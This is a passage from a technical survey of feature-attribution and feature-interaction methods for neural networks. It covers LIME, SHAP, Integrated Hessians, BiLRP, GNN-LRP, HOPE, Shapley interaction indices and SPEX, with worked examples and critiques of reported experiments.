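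Switching features off can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a feature enters as sin(πx) and its current value is 1. The term is zero whether the feature is on or off, so LIME gives it a weight of zero, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from national data and repayment from loan applications. For 100 inputs from each data set, they changed the features that each method ranked as most or least important and measured the effect on the output. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added small amounts of noise. Which methods did best therefore depended largely on how the features were changed. The tests in which AttnLRP did well also replaced features with zeros, so they support its scores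 only for that kind of change.

### The impossibility theorems

Some users want an explanation to answer a specific question, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. If the baseline has several inputs, completeness uses their average output. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

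One feature is enough to show the problem. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and these two functions:

f(t) = t and g(t) = min(4t, 3 − 2t)

The functions f and g both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing the feature slightly from its value at the input raises f and lowers g. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on the total change from the baseline, not the slope at the input.

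Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always construct such pairs. For any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, some model has both. They prove this by fixing the model's behaviour near the input and changing it further away until the feature gets the required score. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

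They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user tries to decide from the score alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. In the worst case, the user's accuracy on rising models plus their accuracy on falling models is at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model uses a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

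The gradient does better on questions about very small changes. In the example, it is 1 for f and −2 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but it has no such guarantee for larger changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the problem occurs in ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple family axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When the input is 1 and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the models.

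They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing.

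This is only limited support for LIME. The experiments used a version that added normally distributed noise to the original inputs and took 100 samples, which makes it more like C-LIME than the usual method of turning features on and off. The tests also changed one feature at a time, so they did not measure whether any method detects interactions.

The theorem does not directly cover LIME or deep Taylor decomposition. LIME's weights need not add up to the change in output, and deep Taylor relevances depend on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The theorem does cover KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values. LIME and deep Taylor decomposition can still be unreliable, as the AND and averaging neurons show.

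Interactions make it even riskier to read a score too literally. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. For XOR at (1, 1), the Shapley values measured from (0, 0) are both zero, yet removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing whether a model responds to a feature by changing the feature many times and watching the output. If the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many queries are enough. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature after five queries, with no false alarms. For ten features that may change together, they estimate that a chance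 above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

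## Measuring interactions from the network's derivatives

If two inputs to a smooth network never interact, the network's mixed second derivative with respect to them is zero everywhere, so this derivative can be used to find interactions. But it describes the network at a single point, while the effect of switching features on depends on how the output changes between their off and on values.

### Why one evaluation is not enough

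A smoothed version of the AND neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows the difference:

g(x₁, x₂) = (1/k) · log(1 + exp(k(x₁ + x₂ − 1)))

This is the softplus function, where k sets how sharp the bend is. With k = 10, g is always within 0.07 of the ReLU neuron. Its mixed derivative is k·s·(1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x₁ + x₂ − 1))).

| Point | Mixed derivative of g |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0005 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
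| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0005 |

The mixed derivative integrates to 0.86 over the unit square, the same as the four-corner difference, 1.00 − 0.07 − 0.07 + 0.00. Nearly all of the integral comes from a narrow band around the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so someone who computed the Hessian only at the explained input, (1, 1), would wrongly conclude that the inputs hardly interact.

The original ReLU neuron has an interaction of 1, so smoothing removed some of it. With k = 100 the integral is 0.99, but the band is ten times narrower and easier to miss. With k = 1 the band covers the whole square and the integral is only 0.24.

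### Integrated Hessians

Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee address this problem in *Explaining Explanations* by averaging second derivatives along a path. Integrated gradients gives feature i a score φᵢ(x), and this score is itself a differentiable function of the input. They therefore apply integrated gradients a second time, to φᵢ instead of the network. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features,

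Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · fᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

Here fᵢⱼ is the mixed derivative, and the point x′ + αβ(x − x′) lies on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. α and β come from the two rounds of integration. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ, which Janizek and his coauthors call the main effect of feature i, also includes a term with the first derivative. Row i of the table adds up to feature i's integrated gradients score, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′).

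For the function 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated gradients scores are 5 and 2. Integrated Hessians splits them as follows:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The entries sum to 7, the output, but the two off-diagonal entries sum to 2, although the joint term 2x₁x₂ contributes 4. The other half of the joint term is on the diagonal because integrated gradients splits a two-way product equally between its factors, and the second round splits each share in half again. This gives x₂ a main effect of 1 even though x₂ has no effect when x₁ is zero.

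In the table for the smoothed AND, each off-diagonal entry is about 0.17 and each diagonal entry is about 0.33. The off-diagonal entries sum to 0.34, well below the corner difference of 0.86. Integrated Hessians therefore detects the interaction that the Hessian at (1, 1) misses, but on a different scale from the corner difference. Its diagonal entries, the main effects, also don't measure what each feature does alone.

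Integrated Hessians can separate cases that first-order scores cannot. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found that integrated gradients gives the same scores at (0, 0), where no feature is on, and at (1, 1), where two features cancel out. Integrated Hessians shows a negative interaction at (1, 1) and none at (0, 0). The Hessian at the input alone would miss this interaction, because the network is flat around all four corners and its Hessian there is zero.

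For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus function after training, without changing the weights. Smoother functions are easier to integrate. They prove that, for a one-layer network, the number of integration points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of the softplus's sharpness. In their experience, fewer than 300 points are enough, and about 50 often suffice.

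The same construction extends to larger groups. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats integrated gradients as an operator applied once per order, so three applications give scores for triples. But the dilution gets worse. For a product of three features measured from zero, the entries that name all three features contain only 6/27, or 22%, of the product. A table of pairs cannot identify such a product. For the study-room function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, it gives all three pairs of objects the same score, as it would if the network combined the objects in three separate pairs.

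### How well Integrated Hessians works

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known interactions. In one test, they trained networks on sums of ten pairwise terms in five features. For each sample, they ranked the pairs by their scores and compared the ranking with the true contributions of the ten terms. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Method | Products of two features | Minimum or maximum of two features |
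|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The Shapley interaction index averages corner differences over all settings of the other features, and contextual decomposition splits each layer's activations into parts.

The Hessian fails on products partly because of how it is defined. The mixed derivative of 10x₁x₂ is always 10, so it cannot track how much the term contributes to a particular sample. Multiplying the derivative by x₁ and x₂ would have helped, even without integration. The low correlations in the last column are also hard to interpret, because the maximum of two features includes separate effects as well as an interaction, and a good measure of interactions should leave out the separate effects.

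A further test used ten features and 20 interacting pairs. The researchers replaced the interactions that each method ranked highest with noise, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did as well as a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index and better than the other methods. It was slower than the alternatives with only a few features, but far faster with many. On 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, the sampled Shapley index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

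On real text, interaction scores suggest why one model outperforms another. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to DistilBERT, a small transformer, and to a convolutional network. DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" interacted positively. The convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". Scores for individual words could not have shown that DistilBERT treats the negation as a unit. But the researchers admit that many other interactions in their examples make little sense to a reader.

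They also applied the method to a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 samples with 1,235 features each. The drug Venetoclax had the highest first-order importance, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and external data confirmed that the drugs' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This is stronger evidence than the sentence examples because the external data did not depend on the network.

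### Similarity between two inputs

Some networks compare two inputs instead of classifying one. They turn each input into a list of numbers, its embedding, and multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The similarity is then

y(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + … + φₕ(x)φₕ(x′)

where h is the length of the embedding and x′ now stands for the other input, not a baseline. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend LRP to this case with a method called BiLRP. It gives a score to each pair made up of one feature from each input, such as a bird's eye in one photograph and a bird's eye in another.

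BiLRP passes relevance backwards between pairs of neurons. If neurons k and k′ process the two inputs at some layer, their joint relevance goes to the pairs below them:

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σ [aⱼaⱼ′ρ(wⱼₖ)ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / Σ aⱼaⱼ′ρ(wⱼₖ)ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′)] · Rₖₖ′

The outer sum runs over all pairs k, k′ and the inner sum over all pairs j, j′. The a's are activations, and ρ(w) = w + γw⁺ gives extra weight to positive connections, as in the γ-rule. A pair in the lower layer receives relevance if both of its neurons are active and they feed a relevant pair in the layer above. Eberle and colleagues derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition, but keep the second-order terms of each expansion because the lower-order terms vanish at the root point they use.

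The ReLU problem does not arise here because the interaction comes from multiplying φ(x) by φ(x′) at the end. Differentiating this product once with respect to each input gives a product of two first derivatives, which is generally not zero even if φ is piecewise linear.

Take an embedding with a single number, φ(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1). The similarity is 3 · 4 = 12, and with γ = 0 the pair scores are:

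| | Second input, x′₁ = 3 | Second input, x′₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input, x₁ = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First input, x₂ = 2 | 6 | 2 |

In any ReLU network without biases, the scores add up to the similarity between the two inputs, which is 12 here. They don't measure whether x₁ and x₂ interact inside the first input, so BiLRP does not find joint effects within one photograph or sentence.

Storing a score for every pair of neurons in a large network would take too much memory. Eberle and colleagues show that running ordinary LRP on each entry of each embedding, multiplying the matching results and adding up the products gives exactly the same scores. For embeddings with h entries, this takes 2h backward passes. For VGG-16, they first compressed the embedding to 100 numbers, which reduced the number of passes to 200.

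One test compared the scores with a known answer, using a network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP identified the matches more accurately with a small γ of 0.09 than with γ = 0, which amounts to multiplying the Hessian by the two inputs. The squared Hessian alone was much less accurate.

On photographs, BiLRP revealed matches that the similarity value alone would not show. VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In sports videos, part of the similarity between frames came from a stationary corner flag, although the network's last convolutional features seemed to recognise the moving player. On faces, the last features relied on little more than the eyes or nose, while features from an intermediate layer used more of the face. Eberle and colleagues therefore predicted that the intermediate layer would be better for identifying people. A simple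 classifier confirmed this on a set of 605 people, with 62% accuracy for the intermediate layer and 19% for the last.

Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP to check a specialised network for comparing numerical tables in astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. The network matched the right pairs of digits, while VGG-16 partly matched the table borders. They stress that they could see this from a single pair of tables. One pair is enough to find a fault in VGG-16, but not to show that the specialised network works on other tables.

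### Captions, images and text

Most of the recent second-order work on transformers also concerns similarity. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applies BiLRP to models that compare sentences and scores each pair of tokens. Because BiLRP combines many LRP explanations, it needs propagation rules that work for attention layers.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses integration instead of propagation rules. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, and scores how well a caption fits a picture by multiplying their embeddings. The method averages the first derivatives of each network along the line from a baseline to the input. The baselines are a black image and a caption of padding tokens. Multiplying the two tables of averages, called integrated Jacobians, gives one score for each pair of image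 patch and caption token. BiLRP also multiplies two tables but obtains them differently, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains.

These scores have a precise meaning. Write a and b for the image and caption, and a₀ and b₀ for the baselines. The scores add up to

s(a, b) − s(a₀, b) − s(a, b₀) + s(a₀, b₀)

where s is the similarity. This is the four-corner difference, with the whole image as one feature and the whole caption as the other, so the method divides the interaction between them exactly. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the scores to predict which part of a picture people look at when they hear a sentence.

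### Walks through a graph network

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node collects the activations of its neighbours, weighted by the strength of the connections, and passes the result through a small network. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) explains such networks with a method called GNN-LRP, which scores walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes with one node per layer, and it can stay at the same node from one layer to the next.

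The same connection strengths enter every layer, so a three-layer network multiplies three of them together. Even with ReLU activations, the output is therefore locally a polynomial in the connection strengths, and its higher derivatives are not zero. Schnake and colleagues prove that if the network has no biases, the terms whose order equals the number of layers add up to the whole output.

Computing those derivatives directly would be slow, so GNN-LRP obtains walk scores by repeated first-order steps. It first divides the relevance of a top-layer node among the nodes that feed into that node. It keeps the contributions reaching each lower node separate, according to the nodes they have passed through, instead of adding them up as ordinary LRP would. It then divides each contribution again in the next layer down.

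Suppose that a graph has two nodes, A and B, each connected to itself with strength 1 and to the other with strength 0.5. Both nodes start with an activation of 1, and the network has two layers that simply add up the weighted activations. The output at node A is 2.25, and four walks contribute to it:

| Walk, from input to output | Score |
|---|---|
| A → A → A | 1 · 1 = 1 |
| A → B → A | 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 |
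| B → A → A | 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 |
| B → B → A | 1 · 0.5 = 0.5 |

Scoring each node separately would give 1.25 for A and 1 for B, which would not show that part of A's contribution depends on B. The last two walks also differ in whether information passes from B to A in the first layer or the second.

Schnake and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They added nodes to an empty graph to activate the output as quickly as possible, and they removed nodes from the full graph while changing the output as little as possible. The table shows the average output, or change in output, during each process for a network that classifies sentence sentiment and for VGG-16, which can be treated as a graph network on a grid of image positions. GNNExplainer searches for the most important edges.

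| Method | Sentiment, adding (higher is better) | VGG-16, adding | Sentiment, removing (lower is better) | VGG-16, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP scores for nodes | 19.58 | 13.18 | 21.16 | 6.67 |
| GNNExplainer | 20.23 | – | 20.37 | – |
| GNN-LRP with γ = 0 | 19.95 | 12.03 | 20.72 | 7.78 |
| GNN-LRP | 20.05 | 14.04 | 20.12 | 6.05 |
| Random order | 15.27 | 7.90 | 22.89 | 11.47 |

GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP when adding words, although Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method". GNN-LRP's gain over node scores is consistent but fairly small.

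The walks were more useful for understanding particular networks. The sentiment network correctly treated "didn't like" as a phrase, while a model that only counts words counted "like" as positive. The sentiment network also treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence. In a network that predicts the energy of molecules, walks along double and triple bonds contributed more than walks along single bonds, although bond type is not an input to the network. In VGG-16, the walks showed how the network combined a dumbbell and the arm holding it into a single concept. This shortcut was already known, but a heatmap shows it only as two highlighted objects.

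The number of possible walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes a walk in a graph with M nodes and L layers as choosing one of the M nodes at each of L + 1 levels. For 20 nodes and three layers, this gives up to 160,000 walks, and the basic algorithm needs a separate backward pass for each one. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) avoids listing them all. Its algorithms find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, exactly for walks between neurons and approximately for walks between nodes.

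### HOPE

HOPE, the method of Xiao and colleagues, aims to replace the network near a reference input with an explicit polynomial. It needs the network's derivatives up to some order n, and obtains them with a chain rule for higher derivatives. If y depends on z and z depends on x, then

y″(x) = z″(x) · y′(z) + z′(x)² · y″(z)

and similar formulas hold for higher orders. One can write them all as a matrix, which turns the derivatives with respect to z into derivatives with respect to x. HOPE works through the network as follows:

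1. It runs the network on the reference input and records the activations.
2. At the output, it starts with the derivatives of the output with respect to itself, which are 1 for the first order and 0 for all higher orders.
3. It moves backwards through the modules and multiplies by the matrix of each one. In a linear layer, the derivative of order m passes through the weights raised to the power m.
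4. At the first layer, it combines the results into mixed derivatives of the inputs.
5. It divides each derivative by the appropriate factorial and inserts it into the Taylor polynomial.

Step 4 works only if the first module is linear. If wᵤᵢ is the weight from input i to the neuron u, and zᵤ is that neuron's weighted sum, the rule for two different inputs is

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σᵤ wᵤᵢwᵤⱼ · ∂²f/∂zᵤ²

This formula is incomplete for deep networks. The full chain rule also contains terms of the form wᵤᵢwᵥⱼ · ∂²f/∂zᵤ∂zᵥ for two different neurons u and v, whose outputs later layers may combine. Suppose one neuron squares x₁, another squares x₂, and a third squares the sum of their outputs. The output is (x₁² + x₂²)², whose mixed derivative at (1, 1) is 8. The HOPE rule gives 0 because no neuron in the first layer receives both inputs. The rule is exact if the network has only one nonlinear hidden layer,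 but in deeper networks it can miss interactions that a second-order method should find. The rule for repeated derivatives in a single input omits similar terms.

The polynomial must also converge. HOPE provides only first-order information for networks with ReLU or max pooling, and large weights are a problem even in smooth networks. Xiao and colleagues drew the weights of a five-layer network with 512 neurons per layer at random from the range ±w₀/512 and compared the tenth derivative with the first:

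| w₀ | Tenth derivative divided by the first |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000000003 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 7.3 billion |

The Taylor polynomial divides the tenth derivative by 10!, about 3.6 million. Even so, for w₀ = 10, the tenth-order term is about 2,000 times the first-order term at a distance of one unit from the reference input. At a distance of 0.1, it is negligible.

In the experiments, tenth-order polynomials from HOPE followed several small networks closely. Xiao and colleagues report that polynomials from Autograd, a standard tool for automatic differentiation, drifted away from the same networks. This is puzzling, because automatic differentiation is exact apart from rounding errors, so two correct methods should agree. HOPE was much faster:

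| Inputs | Highest order | Derivatives | HOPE | Autograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | All | 0.19 s | 5.4 s |
| 3 | 6 | All | 0.10 s | 59.8 s |
| 3 | 10 | All | 0.71 s | Out of memory |
| 784 | 6 | Single-pixel only | 0.05 s | 1,129 s |

The omitted terms account for some of this speed, so the two methods are not doing the same work.

In two of the applications, HOPE approximates the network convincingly. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the function (x₁² + x₂)/2, and around (0, 0) HOPE recovered 0.55x₁² + 0.51x₂ plus small errors. They also replaced a network that controls the water level in a tank with a third-order polynomial that ran up to 3,765 times as fast. Neither tests whether HOPE can find interactions, because the function has none and the controller has only one input. For handwritten digits, HOPE produced heatmaps similar to those from changing one pixel at a time,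 in 0.002 seconds instead of 0.342. But it used only repeated derivatives with respect to single pixels, which describe curvature and not how pixels act together. These applications therefore provide no evidence that HOPE can find interactions in an image classifier.

Mixed derivatives can be calculated exactly for smooth networks. Imoto (2026), in *Computing high-order mixed derivatives in physics-informed neural networks*, works forwards from the inputs and computes the full set of mixed derivatives for each neuron. A weighted sum of neurons adds up their derivatives with the same weights, so no terms between neurons are lost. For a network with four inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons, the method computed all 330 derivatives up to seventh order, including the function value itself, in 0.45 milliseconds per input point. That time includes the gradients for training. Standard methods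 in PyTorch and JAX ran out of memory after the fourth order. Imoto developed the method for solving differential equations, where the network has few inputs.

### The number of derivatives

Images have far more inputs. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, and the order of differentiation does not matter, so the number of distinct derivatives of order m is the number of ways to choose m pixels with repetition:

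| Order | Distinct derivatives for 784 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 307,720 |
| 3 | 80,622,640 |
| 4 | 15,862,504,420 |

The second-order table is easy for a computer to store but too large for a person to read. Dividing the image into 100 patches would reduce it to 5,050 entries and the third-order table to 171,700, but would hide interactions between pixels in the same patch.

Many methods therefore use second derivatives without reporting them pair by pair. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses Hessian–vector products to estimate second-order effects on the log-probability that a language model assigns to the next token. Each product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient and avoids building the full Hessian. The method then combines the results into one score per token, which cannot show which tokens act together. The paper argues that second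 derivatives remain informative when the gradient vanishes. This is often true, but the XOR network's gradient and Hessian are both zero at every input.

CASO, an earlier image method described in *H-Sets*, has the same limitation because it returns only one number per pixel, even though the Hessian influences which pixels it selects. It searches for the change to the input that would most increase the loss according to a second-order Taylor expansion, with penalties for changing many pixels or changing them a lot. *H-Sets* uses the Hessian to find groups of interacting features and reports those groups. Among the methods that start from the Hessian of an ordinary classifier, it comes closest to a readable account of joint effects, because the reader sees a few sets instead of hundreds of thousands of pairs.

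## Measuring interactions by removing features together

LIME switches off many features at once, so its samples contain information about joint effects that a linear surrogate cannot represent. A nonlinear surrogate can recover some of this information. This approach needs no derivatives, so it also works on ReLU networks, decision trees and language models that users can only query.

### Adding product terms to LIME

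The smallest change is to add a product term to the surrogate. With two features it becomes

g(z₁, z₂) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₁₂z₁z₂

The last term contributes only when both features are on. The fit has four weights and four possible samples, so without a penalty it is exact for any kernel. The product weight w₁₂ then equals the four-corner difference that defines an interaction.

| Function | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | w₁₂ |
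|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

All four functions now have different explanations. The single-feature weights have also changed meaning. The weight w₁ is now the effect of the first feature when the second is off, so it is zero for AND, even though removing the first feature from the full input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

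With more features, the surrogate can include a term for every pair, every triple and so on. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits such a surrogate by ordinary linear regression. The weights are the Harsanyi dividends if the surrogate has a term for every group of features, but if it stops at pairs, the effects of larger groups distort the weights. For an AND of three features, a surrogate that stops at pairs and weights all eight samples equally has a constant of 1/8, a weight of −1/4 for each feature and a weight of 1/2 for each pair. The negative weights are misleading, because switching a feature on never lowers the output of this function.

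The number of weights also grows quickly. An image with 100 superpixels has 4,950 pairs, so a surrogate that includes them all has 5,051 weights. LIME draws 1,000 samples per image by default, which is too few for least squares to have a unique solution. The user must either query the network more often or add a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

### Trees as surrogates

The surrogate can also be a decision tree instead of a sum. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) divides LIME into three parts that a user can replace separately: the interpretable representation, the sampling and the model that generates the explanation. Using a decision tree as the explanation model produces rules instead of weights. For AND, the tree checks whether the first feature is on and, if so, whether the second is on too. This tree needs three leaves and reproduces AND exactly, while the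 linear surrogate has an R² of 2/3.

Sokol and colleagues compared a linear surrogate with a tree surrogate on artificial data in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The linear surrogate gave the two features weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and misclassified part of one crescent. The tree followed the boundary more closely and produced a readable rule that assigned a point to the blue class if its first coordinate was at most 0.265 or its second was above 0.609. The comparison used one carefully chosen point and was presented as a picture, without a fidelity score.

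Trees are inefficient for additive functions. A sum of ten on/off features requires a tree with 1,024 leaves, but a linear model needs only ten weights and an intercept. Two features can also share a path through a tree without interacting. For example, an exact tree for the average (z₁ + z₂)/2 has both features on every path.

*LIMEtree* (2020) uses one tree to predict the probabilities of several classes at once, so the explanations of different classes cannot contradict each other. With d on/off features, a tree with 2ᵈ leaves can give each combination its own leaf and match the network on all of them. For eight superpixels, that means 256 leaves, so a tree small enough for people to read usually matches the network less closely.

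### The Shapley value and its extensions

Product weights measure a group's joint effect with all other features off. Methods from game theory average over different settings of the other features instead. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [v(T with i) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, t))

The sum runs over all sets T without feature i, t is the size of T, and C(n−1, t) is the number of sets of that size. The result is the average change in output from adding feature i, over all orders in which the features could be added one by one.

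In the study-room function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, adding the book raises the output by 5 if the desk and lamp are already there and by 3 otherwise. The desk and lamp both come before the book in two of the six possible orders, so the book's Shapley value is (2·5 + 4·3)/6 = 3.67. The desk adds 2 when it comes last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.67.

The Shapley interaction index extends the average to pairs by replacing the change in output with the four-corner difference:

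Iᵢⱼ = Σ [v(T with i, j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)] / ((n−1) · C(n−2, t))

For the desk and lamp, the difference is 0 without the book and 2 with it, so the index is 1. For larger groups, the corresponding difference has more terms. The Banzhaf versions of the value and the index use the same differences but weight every set T equally.

Two other indices require the user to choose a maximum group size. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give formulas for all three, which lead to these scores for the study room with a maximum size of two:

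| | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3.67 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Desk | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Lamp | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Each of the three pairs | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sum of all scores | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The indices differ because they have different requirements:

- The Shapley interaction index requires each score to be an average of the group's joint effect. The scores need not add up to the output, and here they exceed it by 3.
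- Shapley–Taylor requires the scores to add up. Groups below the maximum size get only their own dividend, and groups of the maximum size share everything that larger groups contribute.
- Faith-Shap requires the scores to be the weights of the best-fitting surrogate with product terms. The fit uses the Shapley kernel and must be exact when all the features are on and when all are off.

Faith-Shap's negative score for the desk has the same cause as the negative weights for the three-way AND. The negative score improves the fit of the whole surrogate, but it does not mean that a desk ever lowers the output.

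Scores for pairs cannot identify the three-way product, but with a maximum size of three, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both recover the function exactly. They assign 3 to the book, 2 to the triple and 0 to everything else. For a two-feature AND, all three indices give the pair a score of 1, but the Shapley interaction index also gives each feature 0.5. The indices therefore differ on single features even in the simplest case, while their scores for pairs differ only when larger groups interact.

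The disagreement may matter little if the scores are only used to choose interactions for another model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tried six indices for this purpose and ranked the resulting models (lower is better). The average ranks were between 1.56 and 1.91 with one interaction in the model and between 2.74 and 3.09 with two. No index was best in both cases. The disagreement matters more to someone who reads the scores as an explanation, since the desk's score in the study room can be positive, zero or negative.

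### The number of queries

Computing an exact Shapley value or interaction requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. That is about a million queries for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Thies and colleagues evaluated every subset only for problems with at most 25 features.

Sampling makes the calculation possible but not always accurate. SHAP-IQ uses every query to update the estimates for all groups. It is fast, but its estimates become noisy for larger groups. Thies and colleagues analysed the underlying estimator and derived an upper bound on its variance that grows like nᵏ⁻¹/m, where n is the number of features, k ≥ 2 is the group size and m is the number of queries. With 100 features, obtaining the same bound for triples as for pairs takes 100 times as many queries. KernelSHAP-IQ instead fits a regression, which is more accurate with enough samples but has to estimate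 a separate weight for every group.

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, so listing them all is impractical. The alternative is to assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *SPEX* to explain language models on inputs with up to about 1,000 features. A later study of language models, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), supports the assumption. It found that a small fraction of the interactions it extracted were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

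SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, writes the model's output as a Fourier sum over sets of features:

f(z) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of features in T that are on)

Each set T adds its coefficient F(T) when an even number of its features are on, and subtracts it when the number is odd. AND has four coefficients: ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each feature and ¼ for the pair. A single product term would describe AND more compactly, but Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise. Each one is an average over all the outputs, whereas a product weight for k features adds and subtracts 2ᵏ individual outputs, so their errors can accumulate. Once SPEX has the coefficients, it can convert them into product weights or any of the usual indices. For AND, the product weight is 4 · ¼ = 1.

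SPEX finds the large coefficients with a technique from telecommunications:

1. It draws eight random masks, each of which says which features are on, and forms all 256 combinations of them. A feature is on in a combination if it is on in an odd number of the combined masks.
2. It queries the model with all 256 and applies the Fourier transform to the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of many sets. If few interactions matter, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
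3. To identify the set behind a large coefficient, it repeats the queries with certain features flipped in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped group contains an odd number of the set's features.
4. It does all of this with three independent draws of eight masks, because two large coefficients that fall into the same sum in one draw will usually be separate in another. Each coefficient it identifies helps to untangle the remaining sums.

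Suppose there are four features, and the first and third interact. Flipping one feature at a time reveals this set, because the sign changes only for the first and third. With 1,000 features, this would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code to choose groups of features to flip together. For n features, it can identify any set of up to five with about 5·log₂(n) repetitions, which is about 50 when n is 1,000.

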